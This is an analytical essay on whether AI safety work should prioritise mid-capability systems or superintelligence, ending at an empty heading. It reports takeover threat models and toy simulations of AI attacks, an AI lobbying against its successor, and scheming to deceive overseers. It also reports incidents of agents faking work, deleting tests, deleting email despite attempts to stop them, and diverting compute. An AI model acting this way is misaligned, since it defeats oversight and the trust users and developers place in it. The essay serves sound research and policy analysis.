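# Whether AI safety work should put incoherent mid-capability systems ahead of superintelligence

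## What is being decided, and the terms

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its early theory concerned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The fear was that people would build such a system, fail to give it the aims they intended, and lose control of the future to it. Some writers now expect the first AI disaster to come from a weaker system with a few dangerous skills and poor foresight, which could do enormous damage, including to things it depends on. If they are right, some of the effort spent on aligning superintelligence might do more good elsewhere.

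The decision is which danger a foundation's next grant, a laboratory's next researcher or a legislature's next bill should address. A funder who thinks both dangers are real, and superintelligence the worse of the two, might still fund work on weaker systems because that work is short of people or more likely to succeed. Another who expects weaker systems to do harm first might still fund work on superintelligence because they think companies will fix the earlier problems for commercial reasons. Evidence that a danger exists therefore does little to settle the decision, which depends on how much harm one more grant, researcher or law would prevent.

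Lists of research priorities do not settle which kind of work should come first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends both kinds. It calls for developers to confine AI systems to controlled environments so that mistakes stay contained, and for tests that remain informative when a model can tell it is being tested. These recommendations are much less useful to a funder who has to choose than to one who can pay for everything.

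### Two levels of capability

Writers define superintelligence slightly differently. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) requires only that a system be more capable than humans across virtually all domains, while other definitions require it to be far more capable. A system that could out-plan any government and out-research any laboratory would meet either standard.

Mid-capability AI is AI that can cause catastrophic harm in some domains but cannot plan reliably over long periods or run an economy without people. A model that could design a pandemic virus but could not keep a chip factory running for a year would qualify. "Mid" is relative to superintelligence, so such a system may still outperform every human expert in its strong fields. Some of these systems might also count as early transformative AI, the first AI to change the world on the scale of an industrial revolution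 while falling short of superintelligence.

The best current models may already be near the lower edge of this range. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, warns on the product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that people could misuse the model's skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. But this warning is about human attackers, who can supply the foresight that a model lacks, so it doesn't establish whether a model could do comparable harm on its own.

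This mix of strength and weakness is possible because AI capability is jagged, meaning that it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Two results from November 2026 show how wide this gap has become.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted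 the proof.

Eleven days before Alpöge's release, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The new model achieved the best score so far on the Remote Labor Index, and that score was 41.3%. The next two models in Anthropic's comparison scored about 21%. The index consists of real freelance commissions in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI delivery with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. On nearly six projects in ten, then, the best model fell short of what a freelancer had delivered. (The two results need not come from the same Claude model, so they show a contrast between tasks more than the profile of one system.)

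How hard a task is for people does not reliably predict how well models do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers somewhat older models, found that success on the index did not fall as projects took professionals longer. The models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Models also fall short outside freelance work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

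AI systems are improving fast at tasks they do badly. The top score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the index came out and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, two versions before the current model. Nobody knows whether AI's abilities will stay uneven. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open problem whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or only an artefact of measuring AI against people. The answer affects where effort should go, because if the gaps close within a couple of years, work that is useful only while they remain will have little time to help.

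### Short sight, incoherence and misalignment

Most scenarios in this debate involve agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to arrange a trip searches for flights, compares them and pays for one.

A myopic agent gives little or no weight to consequences beyond a short horizon, like a trading program that profits today by ruining the market it will need tomorrow. An incoherent agent acts in ways that serve no stable goal or that undo one another, such as repairing a database in the morning and deleting the repair in the afternoon. Descriptions of the first AI disaster often include both faults, but they are different, and the trading program may pursue today's profit with perfect consistency. Experimenters also use a narrower technical measure, error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes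 from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A low score does not show that a system plans well, or that its plans are good for anyone.

A misaligned system acts on aims or dispositions that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a coding agent is misaligned if it has to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests instead. If it learned to do this because deleting tests earned a high score in training, the cause is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers meant the signal to measure. In misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm and the system may work exactly as designed, as Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

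Many researchers use "misaligned" more loosely. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, found three concepts of alignment in the machine-learning literature. The first concerns whether a system reliably does its task, the second whether it worsens undesirable trends in society, and the third whether it optimises for bad outcomes in the world, including a takeover. Under the first concept, any output short of the most competent one counts as misaligned, so every blunder is an alignment failure. That usage is awkward here because much of the argument depends on whether the first disaster will come from a blunder or from a system competently pursuing the wrong aim.

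### The premise in dispute

Disempowerment means humanity loses the ability to steer its own future. The blog Cold Takes describes the version that has most worried researchers, in which misaligned AI systems disempower humans entirely and the future contains little that humans value.

A permanent disaster is one from which humanity never regains its numbers, its institutions or its control; extinction is the clearest example. A recoverable disaster may still kill very many people. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie draw a similar line between catastrophic and existential risks, and put the threshold for a catastrophe at roughly a tenth of the world's population. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, a small chance of a permanent disaster can outweigh a large chance of a recoverable one.

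The disputed premise is that an AI could disempower humanity or kill very many people before it is self-sufficient, meaning able to keep itself powered, repaired and supplied with chips without human labour, and that it would then stop working. Such an AI might, during a short task, set off a pandemic or a lasting collapse of the electricity grid. So many people would die that power stations and chip factories would lose their staff, and the AI's own hardware would eventually stop. That would not in itself make the disaster recoverable, because recovery depends on how many people survive and what resources they have.

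A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, treats the same dependence on human labour as a reason for reassurance. It argues that a powerful AI that killed everyone on Earth at once would probably doom itself. An AI with long-term goals would have reason to wait until it had tested whether it could make its own chips and maintain its own power grid, and people would notice those tests much more easily than a hidden aim.

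This reasoning applies only to an AI with long-term goals, as the post acknowledges. A myopic system, which lacks such goals, has no such reason to wait. But according to the post, it is also under less pressure to gain control of resources, and so has less reason to kill everyone. People who expect the first disaster to come from a myopic system therefore need to explain how it could cause mass harm without seeking power, for example through an accident, a badly specified task, or an instruction from a person who wants the harm. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how likely these routes are and how often they would lead to permanent harm.

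### Harms from competence and harms from incompetence

Jha and colleagues sort the dangers by their source. Harms from misdirected competence come from systems that are highly competent at some set of tasks, and the standard case is an AI takeover. Harms from incompetence come from systems that are incompetent at some set of tasks. One of their examples is predictive policing software that has learned shallow or biased associations from its training data.

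Both definitions refer to *some set of tasks*, so a jagged system can satisfy both, even in a single event. For example, an agent with expert hacking skills, told to cut a data centre's electricity bill, might break into the regional grid operator's control system to change a price. If the change also tripped protective switches, the whole region would lose power, including the data centre. The agent would have caused the blackout because it was skilled enough to break in but failed to foresee what the change would do.

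A project on the Remote Labor Index is a small real case with the same structure. It called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome image, but the Center for AI Safety found that it had faked the image with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. The quality of the image hid how poor GPT-5.5 was at 3D modelling. Safety researchers use the word "slop" for work that looks sound to its evaluators but isn't. Slop is a particular problem when AI systems check other AI systems. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, and the judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, partly because catching a fake like this one requires opening the 3D file and inspecting the geometry.

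The distinction matters to a funder because making a system less prone to mistakes can also make it more capable of deliberate harm. In the electricity bill example, an agent with better foresight would have avoided causing the blackout but would still break into grid operators, unnoticed. Jha and colleagues make the same point about hallucination, the tendency of language models to invent facts. Reducing it limits the spread of falsehoods, but researchers who worry about takeover may object because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could be better at scheming against its overseers.

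It is unclear how often this conflict arises in practice. Jha and colleagues make a conceptual argument and leave it to future experiments to measure how much work against hallucination improves the abilities that scheming requires. They also grant that some measures serve several aims at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. Their argument shows that making AI more dependable does not always make superintelligence safer, but not that the two goals usually conflict.

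### The work that competes for the effort

Three kinds of work have been proposed for mid-capability systems. Robustness and reliability work is meant to make a system behave as intended under unusual inputs, under attack and over long use. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities keep skills such as hacking or virus design out of a model or away from most of its users. For example, Anthropic diverts many cybersecurity and biology queries from Claude Fable 5.2 to less capable models. Limits on agent autonomy restrict what an agent may access, how long it may run and which steps it may take without a person's approval.

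Superintelligence-focused work means finding ways to give a system the intended aims even when it is more capable than the people checking it, to detect aims it conceals, and to keep control of it if its aims turn out wrong. Part of this has a present-day counterpart, since AI developers already use AI to supervise other AI. Casper and colleagues count checking those supervisors among the urgent problems.

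How hard the choice is depends a good deal on transfer, the extent to which safety work aimed at one level of capability also reduces risk at another. A method for exposing hidden aims might work on both today's models and much stronger ones. But a sealed test environment that contains a clumsy agent may not contain a superintelligence, in which case funding such environments would reduce risk only in the period before superintelligence.

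## The case for putting incoherent mid-capability AI first

Work that helps only in the period before superintelligence could still be the best use of money, if that is when the first disaster comes. The case for expecting this appears mostly in blog posts and forum essays, and different writers have supplied different parts of it. Assembled, it has five premises:

1. An AI needs less capability to kill very many people than to take lasting control of the world.
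2. Capability rises by steps, so the weakest system able to do that much harm arrives first.
3. When many such systems exist, the first to act will tend to be a reckless or overconfident one.
4. Companies and governments defend themselves badly, so an AI need not be brilliant to get past them.
5. People can work on superintelligence later, but they can work on the earlier danger only now.

On this argument, mid-capability systems should come first in safety work. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, by the pseudonymous writer yrimon, contains much of this argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In it, yrimon imagines how a far-future model, "GPT-20", might kill everyone, then looks for circumstances in which "GPT-7" would do it sooner.

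### Killing takes less than ruling

To gain lasting control, an AI would have to overcome human resistance, stop it from returning, and run the industries that supply its own chips and electricity. Mass killing might take only a single weapon. yrimon's example is an AI that can bribe people into starting a nuclear war. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* describes an even narrower system, a model strong in biology and little else, which a malicious expert could use to develop a new bioweapon.

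yrimon draws a conclusion about safety standards from this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called an AI "powerful" if it can invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of human science, and "safely" aligned if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. yrimon thinks weaker systems need a much stricter standard than that, and simple arithmetic supports the point. If developers released ten weaker systems one after another, and each independently had a 7% chance of killing a billion people, the chance that at least one would do so is 52%.

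Sceptics reply that killing everyone is far harder than killing many. A person of ordinary ability can't wipe out humanity, so presumably an AI of ordinary ability can't either. The technologies that might be enough, such as self-copying molecular machines, would take so much skill to invent that an AI able to invent them could probably also redesign itself, and would be a superintelligence before it did the harm. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* opens with a passage in which Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, suggests that if the first AGI has a messy enough mind, it might master such technology before it understands itself well enough to improve itself.

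That essay also argues that roughly human-level AI could kill everyone if it seized its servers and ran many fast copies of itself that shared the same values and cooperated. A commenter objected that a large, fast, perfectly coordinated population of minds is a superintelligence, and that the first human-level AI might run fifty times slower than a person. The objection seems right, since a population that could out-plan any government and out-research any laboratory would count as a superintelligence whatever the ability of each member. The essay therefore lends little support to a separate programme for weaker systems.

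History doesn't provide much evidence either, because hardly anyone both capable and patient has tried to kill all of humanity. Some such people have tried to wipe out a particular group, and few succeeded, although another commenter found it more telling that any did. The premise is well supported for disasters that kill a great many people but poorly supported for extinction, and it leaves open whether the harm would be permanent.

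### The weakest capable system arrives first

Some people who hold this view draw an analogy with human evolution. Humans may be close to the least intelligent animal that could build a technological civilisation, because the first species able to build one did so before evolution produced a more intelligent species. By the same reasoning, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe would be barely capable of causing one.

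The strength of this case depends on how much capability increases from one generation of models to the next. Suppose that capability lies on a single scale, with a lower mark where an AI can cause mass death and a higher mark where it can take lasting control. Let *g* be the gap between the marks and *s* the increase per generation. If *s* is smaller than *g*, at least one generation must land between the marks. If *s* is larger, and the marks are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the jumps, the chance that a generation lands between them is *g*/*s*, so jumps twice the size of the gap would skip it half the time.

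AI capability may advance in long jumps, partly because training is expensive. A developer who made each model only 1% bigger than the last would pay repeatedly for nearly the same system. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, so AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. Self-improvement could shorten the mid-capability stage further. An AI that needed a year to carry out an attack, but could make itself much more capable in a few days, would leave the mid-capability range long before finishing the attack.

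The strongest reply is that capability is not a single scale. *The Problem* itself predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, as current models already do. An AI might become able to design a virus years before it can run a chip factory, even if both skills improve in long jumps.

But even if dangerous mid-capability systems arrive before superintelligence, they may not cause the first catastrophe. That depends largely on how long the mid-capability stage lasts. If these systems had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk would be about 10% over two years and about 40% over ten. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years of the first dangerous mid-capability system can therefore still think superintelligence is more likely to cause the first catastrophe.

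### Why the first to act may be reckless

A careful AI with long-term goals would have good reason to hold off on attacking until it could maintain its own hardware, as AI Impacts argued. Those who expect an early attack reply that waiting is also dangerous for the AI. Further training might change its goals, and its developer might replace it with a newer model with different goals. Either could be as bad for the AI as a failed attack.

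This reasoning has led to the idea of a *minimum viable takeover AI*, the least capable system that could make a serious attempt to seize power. It must understand that a takeover would serve its goals and be confident enough of success to try. It might still be below human level at many tasks and have many of the odd weaknesses of today's language models, which would also make it easier to defeat.

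yrimon adds a motive for desperate action. Until an AI knows how to give a successor its own goals, it has as much to fear from a stronger AI as people have, so it might try to stop the successor's release even at long odds. yrimon's example is mild: GPT-N urges all its users to lobby politicians against GPT-N+1. One commenter doubted that an AI would behave this way, since an assistant that pursues goals only within a single conversation might help to build its successor without caring whether those goals survive. A system too weak to win also has other options. It could trade with people, ask for legal rights or argue publicly for what it wants.

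However, the case for expecting reckless acts rests on the most extreme member of a large group, so the typical AI need not be desperate. If a thousand independent systems each have a 0.1% chance of acting recklessly over some period, the chance that none does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one does.

That figure is high mainly because the systems are assumed to err independently. If the thousand systems were identical copies that always erred together, the figure would fall to 0.1%. The table gives two cases in between. In all four cases, each system has the same 0.1% chance of acting, and the average number of reckless acts is one.

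| How the 1,000 systems are related | Chance of at least one reckless act | Typical number of acts if any occur |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 63% | 1 or 2 |
| A 10% chance that all share a flaw; if they do, each independently has a 1% chance of acting | 10% | about 10 |
| Ten different models, each with 100 copies that err together | 1% | 100 |
| One model, with 1,000 copies that err together | 0.1% | 1,000 |

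When copies of an AI share errors, reckless acts are rarer but larger. A company usually runs one model for all its customers, so the copies have the same training but face different instructions and situations. yrimon expects the AIs of the next few years to be "weak willed geniuses" that respond strongly to whatever context they are in. Copies like that would behave differently from one another, which puts them nearer the top of the table, but their differences would also let developers use some copies to guard against others. An AI whose copies all kept the same steady goal would be nearer the bottom.

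The chance of a catastrophe is lower than these figures, because most reckless acts would fail or do limited damage. If only one in a hundred led to mass death, the chance of that outcome in the first row would be about 1% rather than 63%.

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) simulates the same effect for AIs that plan an attack. (The title refers to a video-game player who charges into battle before the rest of the team is ready.) A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years they must prepare to have a good chance of defeating humanity. Their estimates average the correct answer, ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, most often at about 3.8 years.

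The first attack comes later when fewer AIs are plotting. For ten AIs, titotal found that it most often came at 7.5 years and was still almost always premature. With three AIs, there is a one in eight chance that none attacks early, since each is as likely to err late as early. Shared errors also delay the first attack. If nine-tenths of the variance in the thousand estimates came from a mistake shared by all the AIs, the first attack would come after about eight years on average.

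In another version, developers release the AIs over five years, and the later ones need less preparation and make better estimates. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. titotal got a well-prepared AI to strike first only by assuming that the earliest systems needed 100 years of preparation, that the time needed fell to one year over fifty years of releases, and that the errors were small throughout. When titotal reduced the 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. These are toy models, as titotal stresses, and every AI in them is hostile by assumption.

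One objection is that developers and markets select against overconfidence. A trading agent that overrates its judgement loses money, and its owner replaces it. That pressure works on tasks an AI performs often and gets graded on, but much less well on the question of whether it could defeat humanity. As titotal points out, that question involves variables that nobody can measure without experiments that would risk exposing the AI's plot.

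A better objection is that the first AI to attack may not be the first to succeed. An AI with poor judgement about whether to attack probably also has poor judgement about how to do it, so most reckless systems would fail. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view, arguing that an AI capable of killing every human isn't the sort that makes clumsy mistakes. titotal agrees that people could probably defeat the early attackers, and concludes that people should prepare to do so, since failed attacks can still kill many people and might build support for stricter controls.

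This objection doesn't apply to accidents, because an AI that isn't trying to harm anyone doesn't have to expect success. In one of titotal's examples, a well-meaning logistics system mistakes a sample of smallpox for a package meant for "smell testing", sends it to a food laboratory and starts a pandemic.

### How competent the defenders are

How capable an AI must be to do great harm depends partly on who is trying to stop it. Kendiukhov (2026) complains in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that most stories of AI takeover assume fairly competent human defenders, so the AI has to be extremely clever to win. Kendiukhov wants more attention to stories in which a moderately superhuman AI wins because people let it.

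In Kendiukhov's central example, AIs and human sympathisers develop a supervirus together. The research is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. Some people are alarmed but can't stop it, and those who could are busy, unconvinced or taking part. In other scenarios, a government orders a laboratory to switch off its safety filters for the sake of competitiveness, or companies decline to use an alignment technique because it would raise costs by 2%. *Slopworld 2035* describes even less competent AI, in a story that begins with the decline of a small architecture firm and ends in a nuclear war that its author says probably won't happen.

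As evidence, Kendiukhov lists real failures. A coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward signal in a training run, so the model learned to write the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. Meta's director of alignment connected an agent to a real email account, and it began deleting messages and continued despite attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In March, Fortune (2026) pointed out that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, had no duty to report such incidents or to let outsiders investigate. Its example was a Chinese agent that had reportedly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

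These incidents show carelessness inside companies when little was at stake, so they are weaker evidence about how a state would respond to people openly building a supervirus. The Covid pandemic is a closer comparison. *Will there be warning shots?* notes that research to make viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted in August 2025, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak as the pandemic's source. But governments have reacted strongly to much smaller shocks, including, according to titotal, the September 11 attacks and the Chernobyl accident.

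Kendiukhov's readers raised a different problem, which is that AI development itself depends on many things working. One commenter imagined bots that are good at hacking but bad at maintaining secure code. They fill the internet with scams and malware until people go back to paper and chip production mostly stops. That would be a disaster, but many people would survive it, and little AI would be left to kill them.

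Incompetence also weakens the case for some of the remedies. If companies won't accept a 2% rise in costs, inventing more safety techniques will do little good unless something makes companies use them. Restrictions on dangerous capabilities and limits on agents need regulators and managers who enforce them. A funder persuaded by Kendiukhov might therefore do better to fund enforcement, or measures that need little cooperation, than more technical research.

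Kendiukhov still takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. The post ends by calling threats from it "super real" and predicting that they will kill humanity if humanity survives that long.

### Whether the work can wait

The danger that comes first might not deserve priority. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the fullest treatment of this step, and it predates the rest of the argument. It compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Many people will be able to work on the later case, but only those working today can help with the early one.

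This matters because extra work usually brings diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that, for a problem of unknown difficulty, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and one more researcher is worth a hundred times as much to the smaller group. The value of early-case work relative to later-case work is the product of three ratios:

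- how likely the early case is compared with the later one;
- how well people today can aim their work at the early case compared with the later one;
- how much total effort the later case will eventually receive compared with the early one.

Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the likelihoods, and five estimated each of the other two factors. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case is about three times as valuable, even though that case is much less likely.

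Cotton-Barratt's second model reverses the result. It assumes that work done today attracts more work in future, so a 1% increase in the effort so far makes total effort permanently 1% higher. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already had. The median estimate is that the later case has had three times as much, so the product is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and noted that using another researcher's estimates could change the answer.

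Cotton-Barratt compared two alternative futures, one where AI comes soon and one where it comes late, but mid-capability AI and superintelligence may both arrive in the same future, a few years apart. Superintelligence would then receive only a little more work than mid-capability AI, which would shrink the advantage of working on the earlier problem. If the ratio of total effort were 1.5 instead of 10, with the other medians unchanged, the first model would give 0.5, meaning that work on the later problem would be twice as valuable. The argument that work on the earlier problem can't wait is therefore strongest if superintelligence is far off.

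Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives another reason to start with the nearer danger. People see distant threats poorly, so work done close to a threat is better targeted. But Ord also describes reasons to start early on distant problems, such as setting a field's course and helping it grow, which could apply to research on superintelligence.

Neglect may strengthen the case for mid-capability work. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post observed that people who take low-competence disasters seriously mostly want to pause AI development, and that hardly anyone looks for other ways to prevent such disasters. But neglect alone doesn't settle priorities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes a parallel claim, that effort goes furthest in futures where AGI comes very soon because those futures are neglected and carry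 more risk of takeover. It separates the probability of a future from the impact effort would have if that future came about. The same distinction applies here, since a danger may be neglected because little can be done about it.

### Which premises matter for priorities

The conclusion would hold even without the premise about recklessness, because a malicious user or a careless operator could cause the first disaster even if every AI judged its own abilities perfectly. It would also hold if governments were more competent than Kendiukhov thinks, provided that some mid-capability systems could still get past them. Both premises raise the estimated chance of an early disaster, and the scenarios make one easier to picture, but neither the premises nor the scenarios show where the next grant should go.

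The case depends on a gap between the capability needed for mass harm and the capability needed for lasting control, because without it there is no separate stage to prepare for. That stage must also last long enough for defences to help, and the work must be something people can't postpone. Any decision about priorities also needs evidence, missing from the five premises, that an extra researcher would reduce the early danger by more than they could reduce the danger from superintelligence.

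Kendiukhov and titotal also say little about incoherence. Kendiukhov's AIs steadily pursue recognisably bad goals, and titotal's plotters follow long plans that rest on a wrong estimate. Such systems are weak or overconfident, but they don't undo their own work. Whether the first dangerous systems will also be incoherent depends on how models fail as they improve, which has to be tested by experiment. The answer affects what a funder should pay for, because a monitor designed to detect sustained plans could catch titotal's plotters but miss an agent that does its damage in one senseless step.

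## The case for putting superintelligence first

A funder can accept that a weaker system will probably cause the first disaster and still want the next grant to go to work on superintelligence. The argument rests on four claims. Most of the risk of permanent disaster comes from systems stronger than the first dangerous ones. The methods for aligning those stronger systems have to work in their first serious test. Such methods take a long time to find, so research must start well before anyone needs them. Finally, good results with weaker systems can wrongly convince developers that they have solved the problem.

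### Where the permanent risk lies

In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) compared the focus on superintelligence to Willie Sutton's choice to rob banks, supposedly because that was where the money was. More powerful minds have larger effects on the world, so most of what people stand to gain or lose depends on superintelligence. Yudkowsky added that this reasoning doesn't assume superintelligence will come soon.

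If a mid-capability system started a pandemic and then stopped working, the survivors might rebuild. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would still be running and could stop them. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, gives two reasons to expect it would. People could build a second superintelligence with different goals, which makes them a threat to the first. And even if people posed no threat, the waste and heat from the superintelligence's industry could make Earth uninhabitable.

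MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Others who share the worry are less certain. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calling 10% over the next 20 years a reasonable figure, although he has also put the risk above 50%.

The first step of the argument depends on which figure for the total risk is right. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) observes that many researchers put the chance of doom between 2% and 20%, based on how likely an early transformative AI is to scheme successfully, meaning to deceive its overseers deliberately and get away with it. Wentworth finds this range sensible for early AI but thinks most of the danger comes later. If early AI contributes 10 percentage points of risk, it accounts for a ninth of a 90% total but half of a 20% total. Someone who doubts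 MIRI's figure therefore has much less reason to treat early systems as a minor concern.

### One chance to get it right

Developers make today's AI usable by trial and error, releasing a model, seeing how it fails and adjusting the next one. *The Problem* argues that this approach stops working once a failure could kill everyone. Developers' methods would have to work the first time they are used on a system able to take over, which the essay calls the "first critical try".

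Testing safety methods on weaker systems has limited value, because a system that can't take over never has to choose whether to do so. The essay compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AI with bad aims could behave as well as one with good aims until it had a real opportunity to take over. Current training also relies heavily on people rating a model's outputs, and those ratings lose their value when the raters can't follow the model's plans.

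Wentworth gives an example of how a method could fail even without a new kind of AI. Today's models reason in text, which a person can read for signs of deception. If developers scaled up this reasoning by several orders of magnitude, the text would resemble the records of a whole society. Nobody could read more than a small fraction of it, and a spot check would miss the context. Some of the text would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was trustworthy. The text might also be a poor guide to what the system would do, just as a charity can talk constantly about poverty without reducing it.

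If overconfident AIs attack too early and fail, as titotal expects, developers will see real takeover attempts before they face a system that could succeed. But developers would learn mostly about AIs with poor judgement, and a more careful system might study the same failures and delay its own attempt.

### Why the research needs a long lead

*The Problem* suggests that aligning superintelligence could take several generations of researchers. MIRI doubts that a well-funded crash programme could do it faster, because it would struggle to recognise a correct answer. Its organisers would have to identify the few people who can tell good proposals from bad ones, while many others had strong incentives to oversell their own proposals. Those few would then need the authority to reject every proposal if all of them were bad.

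If MIRI is right, work on superintelligence is harder to postpone than advocates of putting mid-capability AI first assume. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, the earlier problem takes priority because many more people will eventually work on the later one. Those extra people matter less if people who join late contribute little.

Companies may also neglect the problem of superintelligence. A developer has a commercial reason to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, but much less reason to study faults that will appear only in future systems. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team ten months later, after a series of resignations.

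However, a very long lead time also weakens the case for alignment research. If the work takes generations and superintelligence arrives within a decade, it won't be finished in time even if it starts today. MIRI accepts this and calls for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence. Its first priority is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down the most advanced AI projects. This would include tracking specialised hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. On MIRI's estimates, a funder should fund efforts to delay superintelligence before funding another alignment researcher. Someone who thinks the research needs ten years has more reason to fund the researcher.

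An off switch would also help against weaker systems. *The Problem* gives the example of AIs that get stuck in loops with one another and slow down the internet with their traffic.

### How slop could lead to a permanent disaster

Wentworth thinks early transformative AI is dangerous mainly because people will rely on its research. In Wentworth's typical story, a company builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop. The team has spent its time on current models, knows little about aligning superintelligence, and can't build a superintelligence to test the answer without risking everyone's lives. The team accepts the answer, the company builds the superintelligence, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late to correct.

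This failure can happen without anyone being malicious or the AI scheming. In one variant, the AI is sycophantic and finds clever arguments for the team's favourite idea. In another, the team has a good solution, but a large, slow organisation implements a simplified version that doesn't work. The team might also establish that the AI isn't scheming and wrongly take this as evidence that its answer is sound.

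Slop is a particular danger in alignment research because the work is hard to verify. Suppose an AI makes 100 proposals, of which 5 would work, and reviewers approve those 5 along with a fifth of the other 95. Only 5 of the 24 approved proposals, or 21%, would work. If the reviewers judged the same proposals but approved only 1% of the bad ones, about 84% of those approved would work. Asking the AI to defend or criticise its own proposal may not improve the checking, because an argument that persuades these reviewers is easier to find than a real solution.

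Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude's judgement, because a computer had checked it. No such check exists for a claim about how a superintelligence will behave in situations that nobody can test in advance.

Experts find even ordinary safety research hard to judge. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments, labelled with the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic looked for pairs on which people agree, but still estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time. A plan for aligning superintelligence would presumably be harder to assess than these proposals, which describe experiments that researchers could run today.

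Several generations of AI may come between the first transformative system and superintelligence. Wentworth argues that each generation would then have to help align the next, so an error at any step could spoil the result. If there were five steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be 59%.

Weak systems can also create false confidence. According to *The Problem*, the first AIs to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their evaluators, tend to do it badly, and some observers then decide too early that the behaviour is harmless.

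A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a post that takes up Wentworth's argument, asked why an AI whose ideas about safety only sound good would have better ideas for improving itself. Unless it does, the company can't use it to reach superintelligence. One answer is that capability research is easier to score. Developers can test whether a new training method improves a model's results, and discard the methods that don't. AI might therefore become useful for building stronger AI before it becomes useful for aligning it.

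The slop argument favours funding work on checking AI research, and on training people to understand superintelligence alignment well enough to do the checking. Mid-capability systems still matter under this argument, since slop is one of their faults. But this work could backfire. A commenter on Wentworth's post warned that methods for getting good research out of AI might speed up superintelligence development at least as much as they speed up alignment.

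### Shlegeris's reply

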